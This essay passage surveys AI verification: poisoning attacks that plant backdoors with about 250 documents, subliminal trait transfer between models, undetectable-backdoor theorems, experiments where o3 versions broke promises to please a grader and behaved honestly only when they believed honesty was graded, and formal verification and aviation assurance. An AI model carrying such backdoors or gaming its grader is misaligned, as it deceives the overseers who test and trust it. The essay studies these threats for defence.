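The largest model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens, which is small by current standards. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the network and four to work out the slopes, so this model needed

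6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations.

At about 1.5 billion operations a second, the plain loop on one desktop core would take about 430,000 years to do the training. Training therefore has to run on large numbers of unverified accelerators. Cryptographic proofs could in principle check their work, but Sable's proofs of inference take at least 41 times as long as the inference. If proofs of training had the same overhead, a one-month training run would take more than three years to prove on the same hardware.

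Even that proof would show only that the weights came from running a certain recipe on certain files. The same could be proved of the faulty thermometer network. Someone would still have to find out what a network learns from the data. Reading 260 billion tokens aloud at 250 words a minute would take about 1,500 years without a break, and a reader could easily miss what matters.

### A few hundred documents

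Souly's team tested how many bad documents it takes to plant a backdoor during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the trigger work, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already makes the text noticeably worse.

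Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. A larger model trains on more text, so an attacker has more places to plant documents but needs no more of them. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

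Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers fine-tuned a Llama model, giving the finished model a short extra round of training. They taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples they needed.

Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a text predictor into a safe assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors survived clean later training in models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, and more strongly in the larger ones. In one test, a model with 1.7 billion weights produced the planted output in 0.8% of triggered attempts after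 pretraining and in 4.8% after three further stages of clean training. The model never produced that output on a standard set of ordinary prompts. These success rates are low and vary widely, and the attacker controlled 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share in Souly's largest model.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a different attack, in which researchers planted comments in public discussions to make models favour one name over another. The effect faded after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

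A likely explanation is that a general bias shows up in ordinary answers, where later training can correct it, while a triggered behaviour appears only if the later training data contain the trigger. The thermometer network's blind spot survived training for the same reason.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) described a way for a model to pick up a trait from data that show no sign of it, unlike a poisoned document, which at least contains something suspicious. They instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student also began to favour owls.

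In their later paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student's rate of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. Cloud and colleagues also used a teacher that had learned to write insecure code, which tends to make a model behave badly in other ways. Its student gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions, even though the researchers had removed 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its training data. When they trained a student on the teacher's reasoning about school mathematics, keeping only correct and harmless-looking solutions, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. The researchers read many of the examples and had language models look for the hidden traits, but neither method found them reliably.

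They proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of slopes that shows how the outputs on the unrelated data respond to each weight. On those data, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If the student starts as a copy of the original and tries to reduce the squared difference, its first step is in the direction JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

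Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

and a square is never negative. Imitating the teacher therefore moves the student towards it, or at worst sideways, whatever the data are about. The argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights, and in the experiments traits generally did not pass between unrelated models. Companies often train a model on its own successful answers, however, and this meets the condition.

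This resembles Thompson's attack, with clean-looking data in place of clean source code and a model's successor in place of the next compiler.

The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In the open models they tested, the effect grew and then shrank as they enlarged the add-on, and it vanished when they trained every weight. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one from its training, but in only 13% when there was no system prompt.

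In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) later transferred more worrying behaviour from teacher models to students. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on that teacher's number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's. Another student, trained on number sequences from a teacher that cheated at computer chess, tried to hack the game in 58.3% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

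These students all used LoRA, so the results don't answer Nief and colleagues. They do show that a backdoor can spread this way under favourable conditions, so data that looks harmless may not be safe. Inspecting the data may still help. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method, SALVE, that approximately recovered the teacher's hidden instructions from its data, even when the student had not picked up the trait.

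### Learning to please the grader

Training can also produce unwanted behaviour without an attacker or a software fault. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. The developers hope the model learns to do what they intended, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader is likely to reward. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

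*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

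| Share of attempts that broke the promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Grader believed to reward finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Grader believed to reward honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any invented documents, so the main change was that it became honest when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader over users or developers, though the strength of the trend varied.

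A separate experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by 86 percentage points on average in a version trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

Because the o3 versions came from a run without safety training, the numbers don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues argue that safety training may not remove the tendency, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets the same score as one that shares the developers' aims. If so, a complete proof of the training software would not help either, because software that computes the scores and gradients correctly would still produce a model whose honesty depends on who it thinks is grading it.

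### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some networks, no efficient examination of the finished weights can detect a backdoor planted during training. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company could sell customers a secret way to get approved, such as changing the last few digits of the amount they ask for.

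Their first theorem concerns a bank that only tries inputs and looks at the answers. It assumes, as nearly all cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The theorem holds for every way of training a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories. The company can add a backdoor such that nobody without its secret key can feasibly find an input on which the altered network and the original differ. Seeing some of the doctored loan applications doesn't help anyone make new ones.

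The second theorem covers a bank that can also inspect every weight and all the training data. It applies to a simple type of network with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. The company can backdoor such a network so that a suitable small change to any input flips the answer, yet no efficient algorithm can tell the network from an honestly trained one. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions.

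The company plants this backdoor by running the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampering only with the random numbers. A proof that the program ran correctly would therefore not rule out the backdoor unless it also covered the source of the random numbers. Verifying training would mean trusting, or somehow checking, a random number generator as well as the code and the data.

Language models have many layers, and training changes all their weights, which might erase a pattern planted in the initial random ones. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* calls this the big open question about the result. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, answered part of it. Their theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions:

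- The first layer is a random matrix that shrinks a list of *n* numbers to *m* numbers, and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers never stretch or shrink differences by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The trainer of such a network can plant a secret that turns any input into a very different one with almost the same output. This could make a face-matching system treat two different faces as the same. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the secret can efficiently find pairs that match nearly as closely, and the trainer's advantage grows roughly as 2^(n/m), where the first layer shrinks n numbers to m. Even a detector with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored network from an honest one. Its advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, which is about 1% if the first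 layer shrinks a million numbers to 100.

Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in the 2022 lattice result, someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even better than the backdoor does, so the key gives its owner little extra power. Their theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models, which have no frozen, shrinking first layer. The theorems rule out an efficient detector that works on every kind of network, but leave open whether one could work on the models people use.

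An outsider is also limited in what they can hide in a model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers whose secret enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples, such as which inputs should produce the bad response. To install the backdoor, the attacker needs the model to learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore would not be able to install a rule that was too hard for this defender to learn.

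Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights matched this. The attacker could install a simple trigger rule and the defender could recover it, but both did no better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. The defender's difficulty is getting the labelled examples, since few people see a trigger before someone uses it. Kaneko's argument also doesn't apply to an insider who can choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly, as in the 2022 theorems.

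### How much does it help to remove only one kind of backdoor?

In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman distinguished ordinary backdoors in the software that runs a network, or connects it to tools and other models, from backdoors trained into the network itself. A network with a trained backdoor behaves normally until it receives a special input that would never occur by chance. Shulman was thinking of governments that buy AI systems from contractors or foreign suppliers. An army's systems might start obeying a company once someone gave the right code word.

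A supporter of small verified cores can reply that removing software backdoors is worthwhile even if trained-in ones remain. A software backdoor can copy private prompts or give one chosen user false answers, whichever model is running. A proof rules this out for the inference program if its assumptions about the compiler and hardware hold. But Shulman's software category also includes the code that connects a model to its tools. A proof about the inference program doesn't cover that code, which may be much larger in an agent.

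The supporter's other argument is that a verified core makes test results apply to the system people actually use. Without one, they may not, as during Anthropic's compiler trouble in August 2025, when the weights were fine but the served models sometimes gave wrong answers. Tom Davidson, who studies how people might use AI to seize power, describes in the same 80,000 Hours collection how someone could cause such a mismatch deliberately. A company inspects a model and finds it safe, and then an intruder replaces it with one that has a hidden loyalty. A verified program that checks the hash of its weights would not load the replacement. If its specification is exact to the last bit, a laboratory's results would also hold on every server that runs the same program and weights.

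Running exactly the tested weights is a real gain, but it doesn't fill the gaps in the tests. If a trigger is a random string of ten lower-case letters, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion of them would have about one chance in 140,000 of finding it. Tests of honesty are also weak evidence about a model like the late version of o3, which behaved well when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Such a model may behave differently when it believes that nobody is grading it, even if its weights are unchanged.

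The protection the core adds depends on where an attack is likely to come from. It helps a great deal against a dishonest server operator or an intruder who gains access after the tests, but does nothing against someone who planted 250 web pages two years earlier to poison the training data. An attacker who can no longer tamper with the inference software may turn to the training data.

The core would help investigators again after someone had used a trained-in backdoor. If the server had recorded the inputs and any random choices, they could replay a suspicious answer exactly and know that it came from the weights rather than from a fault in the server. Each confirmed case would also give them one of the labelled examples that Kaneko's defender needs to work out the trigger.

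## Which guarantees about the weights can be recovered without trusting training?

Researchers can prove precise properties of a trained network, such as limits on its output over a range of inputs, without trusting any account of how it was trained. These proofs work for small networks and for narrow questions about somewhat larger ones. Nobody can yet prove in this way that a language model is honest or harmless. The alternatives are to prove that a stated procedure produced the weights, to replace the network with a program that people can read, or to have regulators inspect the training.

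### Bounding the thermometer network by hand

Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a range. Suppose a proof about the thermometer network has to cover every first reading from 3 to 4 and every second reading from 5 to 6. The difference a − b is then at least 3 − 6 = −3 and at most 4 − 5 = −1, which gives

a − b is between −3 and −1, so h₁ = 0

b − a is between 1 and 3, so h₂ is between 1 and 3

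y = h₁ + h₂ is between 1 and 3

These few subtractions cover every pair of readings in the two ranges. They also reveal the fault in the network whose last weight is 0. It outputs 0 for all these readings, so it fails a requirement to report at least 1 for them. The check uses only the weights, so it works even though the training data never included such a day.

Interval arithmetic can produce ranges that are too wide. If both readings run from 3 to 5, then a − b and b − a each run from −2 to 2, h₁ and h₂ each run from 0 to 2, and the computed range for y is 0 to 4. The true maximum of y is 2, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this because it treats their ranges as independent.

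One remedy is to divide the input range into smaller boxes. Cutting each thermometer's range at 4 gives four boxes, and the calculation shows that y is at most 2 in all of them. But the number of boxes doubles with each input whose range is halved, so 20 inputs would need about a million boxes, and a small colour image has 3,072 inputs.

Better tools bound each step with a straight line. Let z = a − b, which runs from −2 to 2. Over that range, max(0, z) is never above z/2 + 1, and max(0, −z) is never above −z/2 + 1, so

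y ≤ (z/2 + 1) + (−z/2 + 1) = 2

The z terms cancel, and the true maximum appears without any division into boxes.

Finding good lines for a large network can take a lot of computation, but checking them is easy. The graph of max(0, z) only bends upwards, so a line that is at or above it at both ends of the range is also at or above it in between. For z between −2 and 2, the line z/2 + 1 passes because it matches the graph at both ends, where the values are 0 and 2. An untrusted program can therefore supply the lines as a certificate, and a small trusted program can test the ends and add up the formulas. If the proof also divides the inputs into boxes, the checker has to confirm that the boxes leave no gaps.

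### What the verification competition shows

Tools that do this for larger networks compete every year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results for 13 of them. For each of the main track's 3,373 problems, a tool had a limited time to prove a property or find an input that breaks it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. It also won the previous year, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), but on a different set of problems, so comparing the two years' totals doesn't measure progress.

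Vibecheck came second with 3,108 problems solved. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, NeuralSAT gave 94, and a new tool called Agate gave 955, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim that none exists is harder to catch because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They accept such a claim unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox makes these claims after searching only a sample of inputs, a method its developer calls unsound, and the organisers still credited it with 204 proved properties.

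The organisers could avoid this by requiring a certificate with every such claim. Ladner and colleagues call that a longer-term goal, as Kaulen and colleagues did a year earlier. Certificates can slow tools down. In a separate 2026 competition, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) entered a version of its logic solver, Mallob, that checks its own proofs as it runs. KIT (2026) reports that this version performed significantly worse than the ordinary one but gave extremely high confidence in its answers.

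Another option is to prove the verification tool itself correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) did this for the part of VERAPAK that divides a region of inputs into boxes. They proved that the boxes together make up the original region and that the process eventually stops. Their proof covers a model of the engine that uses exact numbers, and they could only test whether the actual Python program matches that model. The proof also assumes that the tools VERAPAK calls to examine each box give correct answers. They mention a different approach for another verification tool, Marabou, in which a separate proved program checks a certificate for each answer. That suits a small trusted base better, because the result then doesn't depend on Marabou being free of bugs.

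A certificate that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the program that runs the network because of rounding, as Szász and colleagues demonstrated.

### How large the networks are

The largest network in the competition, VGG16, has 138 million weights, slightly more than GPT-2 small. But the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a proof covers. Some VGG16 problems let only one pixel of an image vary, while the hardest let all 150,528 input values vary slightly. The competition's image-classifying transformers are far smaller. The two that Kaulen and colleagues describe have two or three layers, a simplified form of normalisation, and at most 76,000 weights each, less than a thousandth of GPT-2 small's.

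Proofs are also easier when developers train a network to permit them. One set of problems uses image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, one of these networks classified 83.5% of unaltered images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that it stayed correct on 66.0% of the images when every colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary classifiers get more than 90% of these photographs right, so making these networks provable greatly reduced their accuracy. Even for these networks, the tool reached its 1,000-second limit on about 5% of 60,000 attempts.

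These developers had to change how they trained the networks, but nobody has to trust that training, because the finished weights would not pass the check if it had failed.

### Compact proofs

Jason Gross and colleagues tried to prove how accurate a network is over all its possible inputs, rather than bound its output near one input. Gross explained the method to Daniel Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. The team trained a transformer to pick the largest of several numbers. It had one layer and one attention head, with no normalisation or feed-forward step.

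Running the network on every possible list is a valid proof of its accuracy. If each number can take 64 values, there are 64⁴, or 16.8 million, lists of four numbers, and checking them all takes a minute or two. But there are about 10³⁶ lists of 20, which is too many to check. Correct answers on half of the lists guarantee only 50% accuracy, because the network might get all the others wrong.

A shorter proof has to use some understanding of how the network works. Gross first sets a limit on the proof's length, such as the cube of the number of possible values (here 64³, or 262,144), then sorts the inputs into that many cases and bounds the worst result in each. For example, a case might contain all the lists with the same largest number, second-largest number and final token. The number of cases then stays the same as the lists get longer.

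The finished proof has two parts. A function calculates a lower limit on accuracy from a set of weights, and a pen-and-paper theorem shows that the limit is valid for any weights. Retraining the network means running the function again, but as with a verified inference program, it doesn't require proving the theorem again.

Noise is the main obstacle to doing this for larger networks. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant terms in a sum each have size 0.01. If their signs are random, they usually add up to about 0.3, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 10. Gross is advising projects that retrain networks to suppress such terms, and has not yet met what looks like a fundamental barrier. Even so, proofs were so hard to get that Gross's main aim changed from proving things about networks to using the length of a proof to measure how well researchers understand a network.

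A bound on average accuracy also gives little information about backdoors, because a network that misbehaves on one input in a hundred trillion can still have almost perfect accuracy. MLCert's statistical guarantee has the same weakness. Gross's method can give rare inputs more weight or look for the worst case, but the bounds may become much looser.

### Why "behaves well" is not yet a provable property

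A verification tool needs one formula for the inputs to check and another for the outputs to rule out. Engineers can write both for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation and five outputs that represent the possible advice, so an engineer can specify a dangerous situation as a range for each input and state which advice would be wrong. A language model's inputs and outputs are also numbers, but nobody knows how to write a formula that separates the logits of honest answers from those of dishonest ones.

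The competition's safeNLP problems come closer to language. One of their networks has to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, so that the chatbot can answer truthfully. A separate language model first turns each question into a list of 30 numbers. The designers reworded a question in various ways and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The tools then had to prove that the network recognised every point in the box. The network has only about 4,000 weights, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the lists. A new wording may also fall outside the box.

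A trained network can also define the property to be proved. In the competition's cGAN problems, one network draws a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. If the second network's estimate is wrong, the proof can be valid even though the picture shows the vehicle at the wrong distance.

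A proof that a language model always gets a high score from a harmlessness grader would have the same flaw. The flaw might be worse in this case, since the o3 experiments suggest that training can teach a model to satisfy its grader instead of its developers. The weights would then have the proved property because the model exploits the grader's mistakes.

### Proving how the weights were made

A mistake in the code that computes slopes can be hard to notice because a network may still learn something from slightly wrong slopes. In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill ruled out such mistakes in Certigrad, a training system written in Lean, by proving that its slopes are correct on average. That is the most one can expect when a network makes random choices during training. They then used Certigrad to train a small network that models images, with results comparable to TensorFlow's.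 The proof assumes exact real numbers, but the program used floating point and an unverified matrix library.

Backpropagation is the standard method of computing a network's derivatives, working layer by layer from the output back to the input. TorchLean includes a newer theorem that, in exact arithmetic, this method gives the true derivatives of the network as written.

Neither result would have saved the thermometer network, because the slope of 0 that left its last weight unchanged was correct.

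A proof about training code also doesn't show that anyone ran the code. A sceptic can repeat the whole run, as in Wiblin's suggestion for rival governments, but this takes as much compute as the original training. Verde's referee would reduce the compute needed to settle a dispute between two trainers, though both would still have to do the full run.

In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to check a training run without repeating all of it or revealing the model. It relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without disclosing the data behind it. The proposal works roughly like this:

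1. Before training, the company publishes hashes of its data, its starting weights and an exact description of the model.
2. At every step of training, its computers publish hashes of six intermediate results from each layer. An auditor's devices separately hash the traffic between computers.
3. The auditor picks a step. The company loads the weights it saved at that step and repeats the calculation.
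4. The company produces a proof that the repeated results match the published hashes, and that a random selection of them follows from the agreed calculation. The auditor sees the proof but not the numbers.

For a model with 405 billion weights, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the changes to training would add 2–10% to its cost, mostly because the chips would have to give bit-for-bit repeatable results. They cite an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs, using existing methods, would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. This comparison somewhat overstates the new design's advantage, because the 2–10% excludes the cost of producing the proofs. Splitting each matrix product across several chips, which is common in large runs, would also cost more until someone writes a fast repeatable version.

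Nobody has built the system. Its designers think a working prototype would take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The largest existing system they describe proves a single fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights in about 250 seconds, while a frontier run has millions of steps. Their design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which o3 learned to satisfy its grader.

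Like Lim and Yong's sampled proofs of inference, these random checks can miss a single dishonest step. If a company edits the weights by hand at one step of a million-step training run, an auditor who checks 1,000 random steps has a 0.1% chance of checking that one. Always checking the final steps would help, since later training is more likely to undo an early edit.

Proofs of training would be most useful for enforcing rules about training itself. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations, but regulators rely on the developers to report how many they used. A proof could establish the amount of computation, or show that the developer applied an agreed filter to its data.

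Such a proof would still show only where the weights came from, not how they behave, since a company could truthfully prove that it had trained on 250 poisoned documents.

### Replacing the network with a program people can read

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that neural networks are uniquely good at learning but are not needed to run what they have learned. They propose extracting the knowledge from a trained network and rewriting it as ordinary code with a proof attached. The verified core would then contain the whole system, and neither the network nor its training would be part of the trusted base.

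For example, a tool that analysed the thermometer network's weights might reduce them to a one-line program that returns |a − b|. Given the faulty weights, the tool would produce max(0, a − b), and a reader could see immediately that this returns 0 whenever the first thermometer reads lower. Engineers would discard that program, prove that the correct one meets its specification, and run it instead of either network.

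For powerful AI, Tegmark and Omohundro describe a longer chain. One AI system discovers an algorithm by training. The same system or another then turns it into code and proves that the code meets a specification. People write the specification with AI assistance. Secure hardware checks the proof and refuses to run code without one. AI may write the code and the proof, but never the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro note that a checker can be tiny, citing one for the Metamath proof language that is 300 lines of Python.

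Tegmark and Omohundro expect the extracted code to run at least as efficiently as the network. The evidence so far comes from much simpler tasks. In 2024 Eric Michaud, Tegmark and others presented MIPS, which trains small networks on tasks such as adding binary numbers and then converts them into Python. It solved 32 of 62 tasks. No one has extracted a readable program that can translate French or hold a conversation, and it's unclear whether a short one exists. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the inside of a language model as "far too messy" for easy verification.

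They also argue that this is the only path to controllable AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so a safety property with no proof must be possible to violate, and a sufficiently capable adversary may find out how. But even if every true property has a proof, that proof may be too long to use. For example, running Gross's transformer on all 10³⁶ lists would prove exactly how accurate it is, but no computer could finish.

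Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, raises a different objection, that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. We have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, it would be hard to get data about the starting conditions that is accurate enough to prove anything strong about an AI system's effects. Dickson adds that engineers have known about these limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of formal verification mostly dismiss them.

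Omohundro accepts many of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions. He replies that physicists have complete laws for everyday conditions: the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity. Engineers in each field also have their own formal models, and some researchers are already translating such models into Lean. Omohundro adds that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones with verification in mind. He also expects AI to make proofs easy to produce, just as more capable attackers make them necessary.

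The reply about physics is the weakest. No one can derive how a particular drug affects a particular patient from the fundamental laws alone. Engineers handle most such cases with approximations and experiments, and a proof based on those approximations is only as reliable as they are.

Designing for verification is a better answer, but it works best for a system's own behaviour. A proof can show that a program never runs two motors against each other. Proving that the program will never trigger an undiscovered bug in someone else's database would require a description of every database it might contact. The effects of an AI system that gives advice or orders materials are even harder to list.

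In replying to critics, Omohundro has also described a narrower goal of protecting infrastructure against AI attacks. Software without security holes and hardware that can't leak keys would be valuable whatever goals an AI system has, and people can write specifications for them. Both sides can agree on much of this. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, likes the idea of using AI to develop verified software and tools, but says it can't replace work on AI safety. The speaker argues that verified tools would not be competitive if developers offered them instead of generally capable AI.

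Omohundro's forecast about proofs has held up well, as AI-written proofs for zlib and a compiler stage show. The dispute with Dickson is mostly about what to prove, so this progress doesn't settle it. Easier proofs help only after someone has written a specification that captures what people want from the system.

### How aviation divides the work

Aviation regulators keep training in the trusted base and ask for separate evidence about the training and about the program that runs the trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out this approach in a concept paper, whose second edition appeared in 2024, and began consulting on formal guidance in late 2025.

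EASA calls the evidence about training "learning assurance". A manufacturer has to define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that its data are accurate and cover those conditions. It must also keep the test data separate from the training data, and show that the trained model performs well on new inputs and that small changes to an input don't change the output drastically.

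For the inference program, the manufacturer has to show that converting the model for use on an aircraft, for instance by storing its weights in fewer bits, has not made it unacceptably worse. The code must then meet DO-178C, the ordinary standard for airborne software, which requires engineers, among other things, to trace the code back to written requirements and run tests that exercise all of it.

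The thermometer network shows why the ordinary standard, that a program compute what its weights define, isn't enough on its own. The readings (3, 5) and (7, 4) together run every line of the network's program and produce both outcomes of each comparison with zero. The program meets the standard with the faulty weights as well as with the correct ones, so tests can cover all the code and still reveal almost nothing about the weights.

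SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for the industry, have drafted a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324, that makes a similar division. In the drafts, the training team hands over a description of the model precise enough for other engineers to implement without guessing. This description is close to the specification that a verified inference program needs, and both must define rounding and the order of operations.

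ACETONE, a code generator that researchers in France introduced in 2022, automates part of that handover. It turns a description of a trained network into plain C, structured so that engineers can calculate its longest possible running time in advance. A compiler such as CompCert could then translate the C with a proof that its meaning is preserved. Someone would still have to prove ACETONE itself correct or check the code it generates.

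Formal verification can contribute to learning assurance too. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, supplied the competition with three networks that use sensor readings to estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 weights. Kaulen and colleagues list the properties the tools have to check: the estimate should stay stable when 2 to 16 readings change by 5–40%, move consistently in one direction as certain readings rise or fall, and stay within an expected range under specified conditions. Collins wants checks like these to help convince regulators that a network has no unintended functions.

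A worn bearing behaves in a limited number of ways, so engineers can describe the conditions that a network monitoring it will meet. For a general chatbot, the same requirement would mean describing everything people might ask and showing that the training data covered it.

Learning assurance is also better at finding mistakes than deliberate tampering. A company could keep complete records, pass every performance test and still plant a backdoor like the one Goldwasser and colleagues describe, which requires changing only the random numbers used in training.
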